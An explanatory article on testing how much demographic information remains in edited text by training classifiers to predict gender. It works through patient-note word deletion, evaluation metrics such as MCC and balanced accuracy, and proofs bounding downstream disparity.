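# Predicting a protected attribute from text to test how much demographic information a dataset still contains

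## What the test is and the terms needed to follow it

Hospitals, employers and universities hold large collections of text about people, such as patient notes, résumés and letters of recommendation, and many now use software to sort and classify these texts. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, race or age, on which decisions should not improperly depend. One common precaution is to edit the texts before any software processes them. This edit, called a removal procedure, may delete the words that reveal the attribute, mask them with a blank symbol, swap "he" for "she", or rewrite whole sentences.

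To test whether the edit worked, researchers train an attribute classifier, a model used only for measurement, to predict the protected attribute from the edited text. If it predicts well, the text still contains information about the attribute. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) defined two terms that later work adopted. An attribute has "leaked" if someone can train a classifier to predict it with better-than-chance accuracy, and it is "guarded" if nobody can. They applied these terms to the internal representations of neural networks trained on tweets, but the terms also apply directly to the texts.

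### A small example

Suppose a company holds 1,000 written staff appraisals, 500 about women and 500 about men, each labeled with the employee's gender. An analyst sets aside 200 of them, 100 from each group, and trains an attribute classifier to predict gender using the texts and labels of the other 800. The analyst then runs the classifier on the 200 appraisals it was not trained on, without giving it the labels, and it predicts the correct gender for 196 of them, or 98%. The task is easy because nearly every appraisal contains "she" or "he".

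The analyst then deletes all pronouns, titles and first names from the 1,000 appraisals, trains a new classifier on the 800 edited training appraisals, and runs it on the 200 edited test appraisals. The new classifier is right for 140 of the 200, or 70%, whereas blind guessing would be right for about 100. The deleted words therefore accounted for much of the original score, but the remaining text still contains information that distinguishes the two groups.

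The classifier is trained again on the edited texts because one trained only on the original appraisals would have relied on pronouns. Its score would collapse once the pronouns were removed, even if plenty of other signals remained. Retraining gives the classifier a chance to find those signals. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) retrained their classifiers after each round of edits to letters for applicants to an American medical residency programme.

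### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The 70% in the example might arise because some appraisals mention maternity leave or a football team, or because managers use "supportive" more often when they write about women. Text can contain two kinds of evidence about the attribute. An explicit cue is a word that states the attribute, such as "she", "Mr" or a first name. A proxy is a word or pattern that does not state the attribute but is statistically associated with it.

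Explicit cues are few enough to list. Alexander and colleagues merged two published word lists, which included "fraternity" and "sorority" as well as pronouns and titles. Nobody has a list of proxies, because they depend on who wrote the texts, about whom and in what language. For example, the German word *Fachkraft* ("specialist") is a common gender-neutral alternative to *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had several language models write résumés from identical job profiles, varying only the applicant's name. They then removed the names and neutralised the gendered word endings, but *Fachkraft* still distinguished the résumés written for female names.

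Fairness through unawareness is the view that a system is fair if it makes no explicit use of the protected attribute. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of omitting gender and ethnicity from résumés, and describes the approach as generally insufficient because other features, such as a person's location, can stand in for the missing ones. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to redundant encoding, which means that other features also contain the information in the deleted attribute, sometimes individually and sometimes only in combination, as in a person's browsing history. To measure how strong the proxies in a dataset are, they use the same test as the analyst, mostly on tables, by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features.

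Unawareness has a clear meaning for a table, where the attribute sits in a column that somebody can delete, but a text has no such column. Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) removed gendered words from patient notes in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, and noted that unawareness does not carry over neatly to unstructured text. Someone has to decide which words count as the attribute, and any word left off the list stays in the text.

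### Bias in the texts and bias in the model

Many attribute classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned statistical patterns of language from a large body of general text. A widely used example is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. It turns a word or document into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the standard version), and similar texts tend to get similar lists. Researchers can then fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a specific task. They measure this training in epochs, where one epoch is a full pass through the training examples. The model that predicts the attribute is called the probe, and the choice of probe can change the score a great deal.

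A dataset can be biased because certain words turn up more often in, for instance, notes about men, while a pretrained model can be biased by associations it learned, possibly from quite different texts. These two biases can differ sharply. Minot and colleagues ranked words by how gendered they were in a set of intensive-care records and, separately, in BERT's embeddings. "Grandmother" came 4th in BERT and 3,571st in the records, since the word is female by definition but a patient of either sex can have one. "Flomax", a drug for conditions that are more common in one sex, came 11th in the records and 10,891st in BERT, so an editor who used only BERT to choose which words to delete would have left it in.

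A model can also exaggerate patterns in its data. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) illustrates this with a dataset in which 70% of programmers are male and a model that raises the figure to nearly 90%. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), Wang, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect in images with two attribute classifiers. One predicted the gender of the person pictured from the correct label for the image, such as "cooking", and the other predicted it from a trained model's output for the same image. In one collection, they balanced the data so that each label appeared equally often with men and women. The first classifier was then right only 54% of the time, close to chance, while the second was right 75% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, because the second classifier used the model's detailed numerical scores and the first used yes-or-no labels. Still,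 balancing the labels had clearly not stopped the model from picking up gender in the images.

For edited text the consequence is that a removal procedure changes the dataset and leaves a pretrained model's associations as they were.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic evaluation

Extrinsic evaluation judges an edit by how well classifiers perform on the text. Intrinsic evaluation examines the language directly, by comparing how often each word occurs in the two groups' texts or by examining where words lie in an embedding space. Minot and colleagues used both on their patient notes.

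*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) recounts that "intrinsic" at first covered only measurements on a model's internal word embeddings, while "extrinsic" meant testing a system that used those embeddings for some task. The distinction is now less clear, and some researchers call a test intrinsic merely because they run it before fine-tuning. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) explains that extrinsic measures are closer to the effects on users but describe only the whole system, whereas intrinsic measures evaluate the language model separately.

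In most of this literature, an extrinsic evaluation involves a downstream task, meaning a prediction people want the texts for, such as diagnosing a condition or ranking applicants. Minot and colleagues use the term more widely. They reran two kinds of classifier on the edited notes, one predicting health conditions and the other predicting the patient's gender, and they count both as extrinsic. Only the first is a downstream task. They call the second a "synthetic test", one that nobody would expect to meet in practice. The two scores should be read differently, because a successful edit should keep the health-condition score high and lower the gender score.

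Tests that everyone calls extrinsic also vary in how realistic they are. Lum and colleagues point to BBQ, a popular question-answering benchmark for bias, and doubt that many users would ask a model whether an unspecified girl or boy is better at maths.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and chance

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the classifier guesses correctly. It is hard to interpret without the chance level, the score one can reach without using the text. With 100 appraisals about women and 100 about men, the chance level is 50%, whether one tosses a coin or always answers "man". Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data for this reason, as did Leininger and colleagues.

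Real collections are often unbalanced. Of the 8,992 letters that Alexander and colleagues studied, 69% were for men, so a program that always answers "male" has an accuracy of 0.69. After they replaced the explicit cues, their best classifier had an accuracy of 0.633. They describe this as well above chance, but it is lower than the 0.69 from always answering "male".

Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal group sizes by computing the accuracy within each group and averaging the two. Always answering "male" is right for every man and no woman, so it scores 0.5, which is the chance level for two groups whatever their sizes. The same classifier scored 0.573 on this measure. Alexander and colleagues are therefore right that some gender information survived the edit, though there is much less of it than 0.633 might suggest to a reader who takes 0.5 as the baseline. After they also masked a set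 of proxies, a larger model, Llama 2, reached an accuracy of 0.690, which looks like a gain, but its balanced accuracy was 0.500 because it had begun to label every letter male.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Minot and colleagues report their results as a Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It runs from -1, when every guess is wrong, through 0 at chance, to 1, when every guess is right. The calculation starts from a confusion matrix, a table that sets the true groups against the guesses. Here is one for the edited appraisals in the example, assuming the classifier was right equally often for each group:

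| | Guessed "woman" | Guessed "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal about a woman | 70 (TP) | 30 (FN) |
| Appraisal about a man | 30 (FP) | 70 (TN) |

The letters stand for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, with "woman" arbitrarily taken as the positive answer. The formula is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The numerator is 70 × 70 - 30 × 30 = 4,000. Each bracket in the denominator equals 100, so the denominator is the square root of 100 × 100 × 100 × 100, or 10,000. The MCC is 4,000 / 10,000 = 0.4.

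When the two groups are the same size and the classifier has the same error rate on each, MCC can be calculated directly from accuracy. If each group has *n* texts and the classifier is right for a share *a* of each, then TP and TN are both *an*, and FP and FN are both (1 - *a*)*n*. The numerator is *n*²(*a*² - (1 - *a*)²), which simplifies to *n*²(2*a* - 1), and the denominator is *n*². Hence MCC = 2 × accuracy - 1, and accuracy = (MCC + 1) / 2. An accuracy of 70% gives an MCC of 0.4, as before. In the patient-notes study, a simple probe predicting gender from unedited notes scored 0.69, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84.5%. A fine-tuned probe scored about 0.2 on a different set of notes after an edit, which corresponds to about 60%. These conversions are approximate because real groups are rarely equal. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of the patients are male.

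Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, favour the MCC because it is high only when the classifier does well on both groups and its guesses of both kinds are mostly right. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, also recommends it for imbalanced data. However, the MCC depends on group sizes. Chicco and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right for 70% of each group. Its MCC is 0.4 when the groups are equal but drops to about 0.2 when one group makes up only 5% of the data, even though it is still right for 70% of each group. They therefore warn against treating an MCC near zero as proof of random guessing, and against comparing MCCs from datasets with different proportions. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, also find that the MCC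 depends on group sizes. They show that balanced accuracy does not, because it equals the accuracy the classifier would have on a test set split evenly between the two groups.

All of these measures are affected by chance. On 200 appraisals split evenly between the groups, random guessing will be between 43% and 57% accurate about 95% of the time, so an analyst who gets 55% accuracy after an edit cannot yet tell whether any information about gender is left.

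## Removing gendered words from patient notes and re-running the classifiers

In 2021 Minot and colleagues deleted words in stages from a large collection of intensive-care notes, starting with the words that best separated women's notes from men's. They retrained their gender and diagnosis classifiers at each stage. *ACM Transactions on Computing for Healthcare* published the study in 2022. Minot repeated the main results unchanged, with some added detail, in a doctoral dissertation, *Gauge against the machine* (2022).

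The notes came from MIMIC-III, a research database of more than two million documents on 46,520 intensive care patients. It records each patient's sex and diagnoses, coded in the international ICD-9 system, so the researchers had labels for both kinds of classifier. They kept nursing notes, physicians' notes and discharge summaries, and only from patients with at least three documents. They left out documents such as radiology reports, which are short and cover little of a patient's general health. They also removed numbers and dates, because a high body weight, for instance, would have suggested that the patient was a man. The same paper also compares nearest-neighbour and fine-tuned probes in a smaller experiment on about 1,300 notes from another source.

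### Ranking the words

The researchers counted how often each word occurred in the notes about women and in the notes about men, then ranked the words in each group from most to least common. "Wife" ranked 245.5 in men's notes and 5,545 in women's. Ranks can be fractional because words with equal counts share the average of the positions they occupy. Words that never occur in one group's notes tie for last place in that group.

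To compare the two lists they used rank-turbulence divergence, a measure that Dodds, Minot and colleagues (2020), in *Allotaxonometry and rank-turbulence divergence*, introduced for any pair of ranked lists, such as baby names in two different years. Ranks suit this case because the women's notes contained only 43% of all the words, which makes raw counts misleading. Proportions would correct for that, but Dodds and colleagues point out that a sample gives poor estimates of how frequent rare words are. The measure adds up a contribution from every word, and the formula for one word's contribution is

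$$c = \left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\,\bigl|\,W^{-\alpha}-M^{-\alpha}\,\bigr|^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha}}$$

Here *W* and *M* are the word's ranks in the women's and men's notes, and α is a setting the researcher chooses. A negative power means 1 divided by the positive power, so a rare word, which has a high rank number, gives a small value. The divergence is the sum of *c* over all words. Minot and colleagues set α to 1/3, which makes the factor in front 4 and the outer exponent 3/4.

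For "wife", the cube root of 5,545 is 17.70 and the cube root of 245.5 is 6.26. Their reciprocals are 0.0565 and 0.1597, which differ by 0.1032. Raising that to the power 3/4 gives 0.182, and multiplying by 4 gives a contribution of 0.73. "Coronary" had rank 560 in women's notes and 349 in men's. The reciprocals of the cube roots are 0.1213 and 0.1420, they differ by only 0.0207, and the contribution comes to 0.22. (One supplementary table gives the ranks of "wife" the other way round, evidently by mistake. The contribution is the same either way, because the formula uses the absolute difference.)

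The setting α controls how much rare words count. As α approaches 0, a word's contribution approaches the logarithm of the ratio between its two ranks, so a move from 10th to 20th place counts as much as a move from 10,000th to 20,000th. As α grows large, the contribution approaches 1 divided by the smaller of the two ranks, and the most common words dominate. The table applies the formula to "wife", "coronary" and the drug name "Flomax".

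| Word | Rank in women's notes | Rank in men's notes | α near 0 | α = 1/3 | α very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wife | 5,545 | 245.5 | 3.12 | 0.73 | 0.0041 |
| coronary | 560 | 349 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.0029 |
| Flomax | 17,520.5 | 4,095.5 | 1.45 | 0.24 | 0.0002 |

"Flomax" contributes three times as much as "coronary" when α is near 0, and the two contribute almost equally when α is 1/3. When α is very large, "coronary" contributes about twelve times as much as "Flomax".

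Dodds and colleagues set α to 1/3 by eye, because it produced a list that mixed common and rare words. As an example, they compared Twitter on the day after the 2016 American election with Twitter during the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville. "Trump" fell from 11th to 60th place and "Charlottesville" rose from 67,220th to 113th, and with α at 1/3 the two words contribute about equally to the divergence. Minot and colleagues also checked by eye that 1/3 was acceptable for the patient notes. A different α would have put different words at the top, so phrases such as "10% of the divergence" are meaningful only for this choice of α. The measure is still in use, and *A suite of allotaxonometric tools for the comparison of complex systems* (St-Onge, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) describes software for it in three programming languages.

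Dodds and colleagues originally also divided the sum by a normalising factor, so that the total is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for lists with no words in common. Minot and colleagues omit this factor, which doesn't affect the deletions because dividing every contribution by the same number changes neither the order of the words nor each word's share of the total.

### Deleting from the top

The researchers ranked the words by their contribution to the divergence, largest first. To trim 10% of the divergence, they took words from the top of the list until their contributions added up to 10% of the total, and replaced every occurrence of those words with a space. In MIMIC-III this took 268 words. Contributions shrink down the list, so each additional 10% requires deleting many more words than the last.

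Pronouns contributed most, but medical words ranked just below them. A supplementary table, which seems to leave out the pronouns, ranks "wife", "m", "f" and "husband" first to fourth. "Prostate" and "breast" come next, and "ovarian", "uterine", "Flomax", "hypothyroidism" and "osteoporosis" are all in the top 13. "Coronary" is 18th, so even with the pronouns added back it must be among the first 268. The first round of deletion therefore removed far more than the explicit cues.

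Some of these words refer to relatives. Minot explains that "husband" and "wife" often refer to a spouse who gave information about the patient, and that "daughter" is more common in women's notes apparently because daughters more often gave information about their mothers. Other words relate to illness, such as "parathyroid," which probably refers to a gland disorder that doctors diagnose 3.3 times as often in women as in men.

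In *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing*, a review of the field, Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024) criticize this procedure as a naive removal of the most gendered words that erased medically valuable terms such as "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis". The objection is partly fair, since a doctor could hardly work from such a note. But a list that spared "prostate" would have failed to hide the patient's gender, because the word is an almost certain sign that the patient is male. Minot and colleagues also never proposed that doctors read the trimmed notes. They used them as input for classifiers, and the resulting loss in the classifiers' performance can be measured.

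### What happened to the gender score

The gender test on MIMIC-III used fine-tuned BERT and Clinical BERT models. Clinical BERT is a version of BERT trained further on clinical text. On the original notes, both models had an MCC above 0.9, which corresponds to roughly 95% accuracy. Deleting the first 268 words lowered the MCC to about 0.2.

Further deletion lowered the score much more slowly. The score reached about 0, no better than chance, when the researchers had removed words that made up nearly 80% of the divergence. Minot adds in the dissertation that the score was slightly negative at maximum trimming.

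This pattern suggests that a few hundred words provided most of the signal the classifier used. The remaining signal, about 0.2, came from a very long list of words that were each only weakly predictive. For example, "alcoholic" ranked 2,952nd in men's notes and 3,885.5th in women's, so one occurrence is weak evidence that the patient is a man, but a classifier can combine many such words.

### What happened to the diagnoses

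The researchers then trained Clinical BERT to predict each of the ten most common diagnoses in the database. For each diagnosis, the comparison patients had at least one of the other nine, which makes the task harder than distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. The table shows the model's score on the original notes and the share of patients with each diagnosis who were women.

| Diagnosis | Women among patients | MCC before deletion |
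|---|---|---|
| Coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) | 35% | 0.67 |
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | 43% | 0.53 |
| Diabetes | 43% | 0.53 |
| Congestive heart failure | 47% | 0.51 |
| Hyperlipidemia (high blood fats) | 41% | 0.46 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 46% | 0.43 |
| Esophageal reflux | 47% | 0.43 |
| High blood pressure | 45% | 0.41 |
| Acute kidney failure | 43% | 0.29 |
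| Urinary tract infection | 61% | 0.23 |

These scores are modest. Minot and colleagues wanted a baseline from which to measure losses and did not try to build the best possible diagnostic model.

Light trimming barely reduced the classifiers' performance. For atrial fibrillation, the MCC among male patients was 0.48 both before any deletion and after the first 10% was deleted. Minot reports in the dissertation that some scores rose slightly in individual trials at low levels of trimming. For six of the ten diagnoses, the researchers saw no noteworthy decline until they had removed about 80% of the divergence.

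At maximum trimming, the classifiers for most diagnoses had lost between 5% and 40% of their original MCC. For a classifier that started at 0.53, as the one for diabetes did, a 5% loss would leave about 0.50, while a 40% loss would be serious, leaving about 0.32.

It is unclear how much text was removed at the maximum level. In the running text, Minot and colleagues put the highest level they discuss at 80% of the divergence, but the caption of the figure showing these losses gives 70%. Both numbers also appear in the dissertation, where the legend of another figure stops at 59.9%. The losses above were therefore measured at a level somewhere between about 60% and 80%.

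Urinary tract infection was the exception, as its classifier lost all predictive power. Minot and colleagues suggest this may be due to anatomical differences in how the infection presents in women and men. Urinary tract infection was also the only one of the ten diagnoses with more female than male patients, so the original classifier may have relied partly on the patient's gender. But this classifier was the weakest to begin with, so a small disturbance could have reduced it to chance, and the experiment cannot distinguish among these explanations.

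### Why the two scores belong together

Deleting every word would have lowered the gender classifier's score to exactly 0, but it would also have made the notes useless. The gender score therefore needs to be compared with scores on a useful task, such as predicting diagnoses. If the gender score falls and the diagnosis scores stay about the same, the deleted words mattered much more for gender than for the diagnoses. If all the scores fall together, the deletions mainly destroyed information of every kind.

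The first 10% of trimming removed more than three quarters of the gender classifier's MCC, with no measurable loss for the atrial fibrillation classifier. Trimming to the maximum removed the last 0.2 from the gender classifier's MCC, but it also removed up to 40% of the MCC for most diagnoses. The right level depends on how much the remaining gender signal matters to a hospital. Minot and colleagues leave the choice to the people who will use the notes, and suggest that they look through the list of deleted words before deciding.

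The classifiers for gender and urinary tract infection both lost all their predictive performance, but the gender score fell from above 0.9 and the urinary tract infection score from about 0.2. Minot and colleagues point out that the absolute loss was far larger for gender than for any diagnosis.

Minot and colleagues argue that diagnoses could still be predicted after the trimming because gendered words and medical words are mostly different. They computed BERT embeddings for 163,539 distinct words from the notes and measured how close each was to groups of female words, such as "her" and "lady", and male words. The words formed two clusters, with mainly everyday English closer to the gendered words and mainly medical terms further away. Trimming the first 1% of the divergence removed words from both clusters, but everyday words accounted for far more of the deleted occurrences. The researchers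 warn that the method may work less well on texts where the two vocabularies overlap more.

The table of diagnoses suggests another reason. Women made up 44% of the patients in the database and between 41% and 47% of the patients with eight of the ten diagnoses. For those eight, knowing a patient's gender would hardly help predict the diagnosis, so hiding it could hardly make the predictions worse. These ten common diagnoses are therefore a lenient test of a procedure that deletes words such as "prostate" and "osteoporosis".

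Minot and colleagues also ran a broader check on 123 conditions, each with at least 1,000 patients. Several of these were exclusively male, including an enlarged prostate and a history of prostate cancer. They used a much simpler classifier based on how often each word occurs in a note, with less weight given to words that occur in many notes. After they trimmed 50% of the divergence, scores for most conditions were relatively unaffected. They found little relation between how much a condition's score dropped and how many of its patients were women. The coefficient of determination was −2.48, and a negative value means that the fitted relation predicted the drops worse than assuming the average drop for every condition. These results are reassuring on average, but they did not separately discuss the prostate conditions, where one would expect the most damage.

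### Weak points in the design

Minot and colleagues chose which words to delete by comparing all the women's notes with all the men's, and they deleted those words before dividing the collection into training and test notes. The gender labels of the test notes therefore influenced which words were deleted from them. If a rare word happens by chance to occur more often in the test notes about women, the procedure counts it as gendered and deletes it, although it would be harmless in new notes from the same hospital. The remaining words are balanced between the groups in this collection but may be less balanced in new notes. The score of 0.2 is therefore probably a little lower than deleting the same 268 words would give on new notes. The distortion should be small for common words, which occur thousands of times, and larger for the rare words that heavy trimming also deletes.

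The same procedure could explain a score below zero. If a surviving word is equally common in women's and men's notes overall, but more common in women's notes in the training set, it must be more common in men's notes in the test set. A classifier that learned the training pattern would then guess wrong slightly more often than right. Random variation would explain a slightly negative score just as well.

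How serious this is depends on the purpose. A hospital cleaning one fixed collection of notes can reasonably use all the labels it has, but one that wants a list of words to delete from every future note should draw up the list from one set of patients and test it on another.

Separating the patients also matters because MIMIC-III has on average more than 40 documents per patient. If a patient's notes are in both the training and test sets, a classifier can learn to recognise the patient from an unusual combination of illnesses and repeat the label from training. That would raise both the gender and diagnosis scores, and it could make the diagnosis scores look more robust to deletion than they are. Minot and colleagues do not say, in the 2021 version or in the dissertation, whether they kept each patient's notes on one side of the split. The only rule they give is a minimum of three documents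 per patient.

Clinical BERT raises a related problem because it was trained on notes from MIMIC-III. It had probably processed many of the test notes, pronouns included, before Minot and colleagues deleted anything. Nobody knows how much this affected the scores.

Deletion also shortens the notes. Their lengths stayed fairly stable up to about 30% of the divergence, but many notes shrank drastically at higher levels, which is an alternative explanation for the late declines in all the scores. Deletion could have the opposite effect on the many notes that exceed BERT's limit of 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Minot and colleagues tried splitting long notes into pieces and combining the predictions, but decided that the gain was too small to justify doing so. If the classifier processes only the start of a note, deleting words there makes room for later text, which may have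 helped some of the diagnosis scores hold up.

Minot and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of privacy and do not claim to have removed bias completely. At 10% trimming, the gender score of 0.2 is still above chance. In the dissertation, Minot also warns that intensive-care notes may contain less detailed social histories than a family doctor's notes, so the list of gendered words could differ in other settings.

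### Deleting and rewriting

Replacing words with spaces leaves broken sentences. Minot and colleagues describe it as an extreme case, chosen for its simplicity, and suggest that later work could substitute a generic symbol or other words of the same kind. Alexander and colleagues replaced each proxy in their recommendation letters with a mask symbol.

Researchers can now also have a language model rewrite the text. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares language models' triage advice with that of physicians, used a model prompted as a medical text editor to make each case gender-neutral. Under its instructions, "66-year-old male" becomes "66-year-old patient", "he" becomes "they", and "28F", which Reddit users write for a 28-year-old woman, becomes "28". The sentences stay readable, and the model must leave all other medical content unchanged. Minot and colleagues made the opposite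 choice. Rewriting this way keeps the medical vocabulary that Anadria and colleagues wanted to preserve, but a case that mentions the patient's prostate still reveals that the patient is male.

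## Why the ability to predict the attribute limits what other classifiers can do

A hospital that releases edited notes cannot know every classifier that other people will later train on them. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, describe the general case as a data owner who sells data to vendors with unknown aims. Some vendors want accurate predictions and do not care about fairness, and others may actively want to discriminate. The owner can still learn something about all of their classifiers at once by training an attribute classifier. The argument runs as follows:

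1. A downstream classifier's only input is the text.
2. It can therefore treat two groups differently only as far as their texts differ.
3. A classifier trained to predict the attribute measures how far the texts differ.
4. Its score therefore limits the disparity that any other classifier can produce.

Disparity here means the group gap, the difference between the rates at which a classifier gives two groups a favourable prediction. If a résumé filter shortlists 50% of the men and 30% of the women, its group gap is 0.20. Researchers call a gap of 0 demographic parity.

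The claim about the input can easily be false in practice. For example, a résumé filter may also receive a photograph or a postcode, or a manager may set a lower pass mark for one group. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the guarantee to cases where neither the classifier nor its decision threshold uses the attribute.

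The limit applies however the classifier was built, because even a pretrained model with strong associations of its own gives the same text the same prediction, whoever the text is about. If the edited texts about women and men had exactly the same distribution, even a heavily biased model would give both groups favourable predictions at the same rate.

### The proof for two groups

Suppose that after an edit a company's staff appraisals come in only three kinds, distributed like this:

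| Kind of appraisal | Share of women's appraisals | Share of men's appraisals |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "supportive" | 50% | 30% |
| Contains neither word | 30% | 30% |
| Contains "decisive" | 20% | 40% |

The total variation distance between the two groups is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between a set's share in one group and its share in the other. The share of "supportive" appraisals differs by 20 percentage points. Adding the appraisals with neither word gives 80% against 60%, again a difference of 20 points. No other set gives a larger difference, so the distance is 0.20.

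Any classifier that answers yes or no favours some set of texts. Its group gap is the difference between the share of each group's texts in that set. The total variation distance is the largest such difference over all possible sets, so the gap cannot exceed it. A program that promotes people with "supportive" appraisals favours 50% of the women and 30% of the men, and its gap of 20 percentage points equals the limit. A program that promotes people with either word favours 70% of each group and has no gap.

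An attribute classifier also picks out a set, the texts for which it guesses "woman". Call this set *H*, and write *W*(*H*) and *M*(*H*) for its shares of the women's and men's texts. The classifier is right for *W*(*H*) of the women and 1 - *M*(*H*) of the men, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{W(H) + 1 - M(H)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{W(H) - M(H)}{2}$$

The best possible attribute classifier makes *W*(*H*) - *M*(*H*) as large as it can be, and that maximum is the total variation distance *d*. (If a set is commoner among men, the remaining texts are commoner among women by the same amount, so the direction does not matter.) Writing *b* for the balanced accuracy of the best classifier gives *b* = 1/2 + *d*/2, and therefore

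$$\text{group gap of any classifier} \le d = 2b - 1$$

In the example, the best classifier guesses "woman" for "supportive" and "man" for everything else. This is correct for 50% of the women and 70% of the men, so *b* is 0.60 and no classifier can have a gap above 0.20. The limit is 0 when *b* is 0.5, and there is effectively no limit when *b* is 1.

Madras and colleagues give a shorter proof. Any downstream classifier with a group gap can be used to predict the attribute by treating each favourable prediction as a guess that the person belongs to the favoured group. This attribute classifier has a balanced accuracy of 1/2 plus half the gap, so the best attribute classifier must do at least as well.

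The limit also applies to software that produces scores. Shortlisting every résumé above a cutoff score is a yes-or-no classification, so the limit holds at every cutoff. It applies to embeddings too. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) uses the rule that a model's predictions for two groups cannot be further apart than the representations it computes them from. By the same rule, an embedding cannot separate the groups better than the text does. A limit for the text therefore applies to all its embeddings, but a limit for one embedding does not apply to the text or to other embeddings.

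The limit 2*b* - 1 has the same form as the conversion from accuracy to MCC. The gender score of about 0.2 that remained in the patient notes after the first round of deletion therefore corresponds to a maximum group gap of roughly 0.2.

### An earlier version for tables

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) makes the same argument for tabular data, starting from American employment law. A procedure has disparate impact if it looks neutral but has widely different outcomes for different groups. In the case that established the doctrine, the Duke Power Company selected workers by intelligence tests and high-school diplomas, both of which correlated with race. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one sign of disparate impact is that one group's selection rate is no more than 80% of the other's.

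Feldman and colleagues imagine an employer, Alice, who uses an algorithm to hire people, and an inspector, Bob, who has the data but not the algorithm. Bob tries to predict the protected attribute from the other columns. If he cannot, then no algorithm, including Alice's, can have a disparate impact on those data.

Their rule is about a ratio of selection rates, but it follows from the formula above. If the disadvantaged group's selection rate is β, a classifier breaks the 80% rule when the other group's rate is at least β / 0.8, or 1.25β. The gap between the two rates is then at least 0.25β, so some attribute classifier must have a balanced accuracy of at least 1/2 + β/8.

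| Selection rate, disadvantaged group | Rate of the other group that breaks the rule | Gap | Balanced accuracy Bob must rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| 4% | 5% | 0.01 | 0.505 |

The method breaks down when few people are selected. In the last row, Bob would have to distinguish a balanced accuracy of 0.505 from guessing. A limit of 0.20 on the gap also offers little protection in such cases, since a firm that hires 20% of the men and none of the women satisfies it. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) also notes that a high balanced error does not rule out disparate impact, although knowing the actual selection rates can settle the matter. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company under investigation could exploit this weakness by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers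 β.

They tried the certificate on three datasets, including the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters from a Supreme Court case. The certificate wrongly cleared the data only a few times, always very close to the threshold.

### Equal rates do not mean equal errors

In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg prove the zero case, where the attribute cannot be predicted better than chance, for the internal representations of text classifiers. In their balanced data, a tweet's author has a 0.5 chance of belonging to each group. If the representation is guarded, that chance is still 0.5 given the representation, so the group and the representation are independent. Because the classifier's prediction depends only on the representation, it is also independent of the group, which is demographic parity.

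Equal overall prediction rates do not guarantee equality of odds, which requires equal rates among people with the same true label. They claim that a guarded representation guarantees both, but their proof wrongly infers from the equality of two sums that the individual terms are equal. Suppose half of the women and half of the men are qualified for a job. A classifier selects 80% of the qualified women and 20% of the unqualified women, but 60% of the qualified men and 40% of the unqualified men. It selects 50% of each group, so the group gap is 0, yet a qualified woman has a better chance of being selected than a qualified man.

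Parikh and colleagues state that selection rates are equal across groups if the representation is independent of the attribute overall. For equality of odds, they add, it must be independent of the attribute among people who share the same true label. Madras and colleagues test for this second condition by also giving the attribute classifier the true label. With patient notes, an analyst could do much the same by predicting gender separately among patients with and without diabetes.

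### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

The formula contains *b*, the score of the best possible attribute classifier, but an analyst can only measure the scores of trained classifiers. If a trained classifier has a balanced accuracy of 0.60, then *b* is at least 0.60, and a gap of 0.20 is possible because that classifier has such a gap itself if "woman" counts as the favourable answer. But *b* might be 0.75, in which case another classifier could have a gap of 0.50.

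A high score is evidence that the information is present, but a low score shows only that one classifier failed to find it. High scores also have sampling error. With 200 balanced test texts, a measured accuracy of 0.60 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 0.53 and 0.67, and so with a gap between about 0.06 and 0.34 for that classifier.

Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to predict sentiment from tweets while also training it to defeat an attribute classifier that predicted the author's race from the network's representation. After 50 epochs the attribute classifier was right 49.0% of the time, so the race information seemed to be gone. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the earlier training. Because the data were balanced, these scores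 imply possible gaps of at least 0.12 and 0.19, whereas the original 49.0% had suggested almost no gap. Training against five attribute classifiers at once lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%, and none of their variations removed the information completely.

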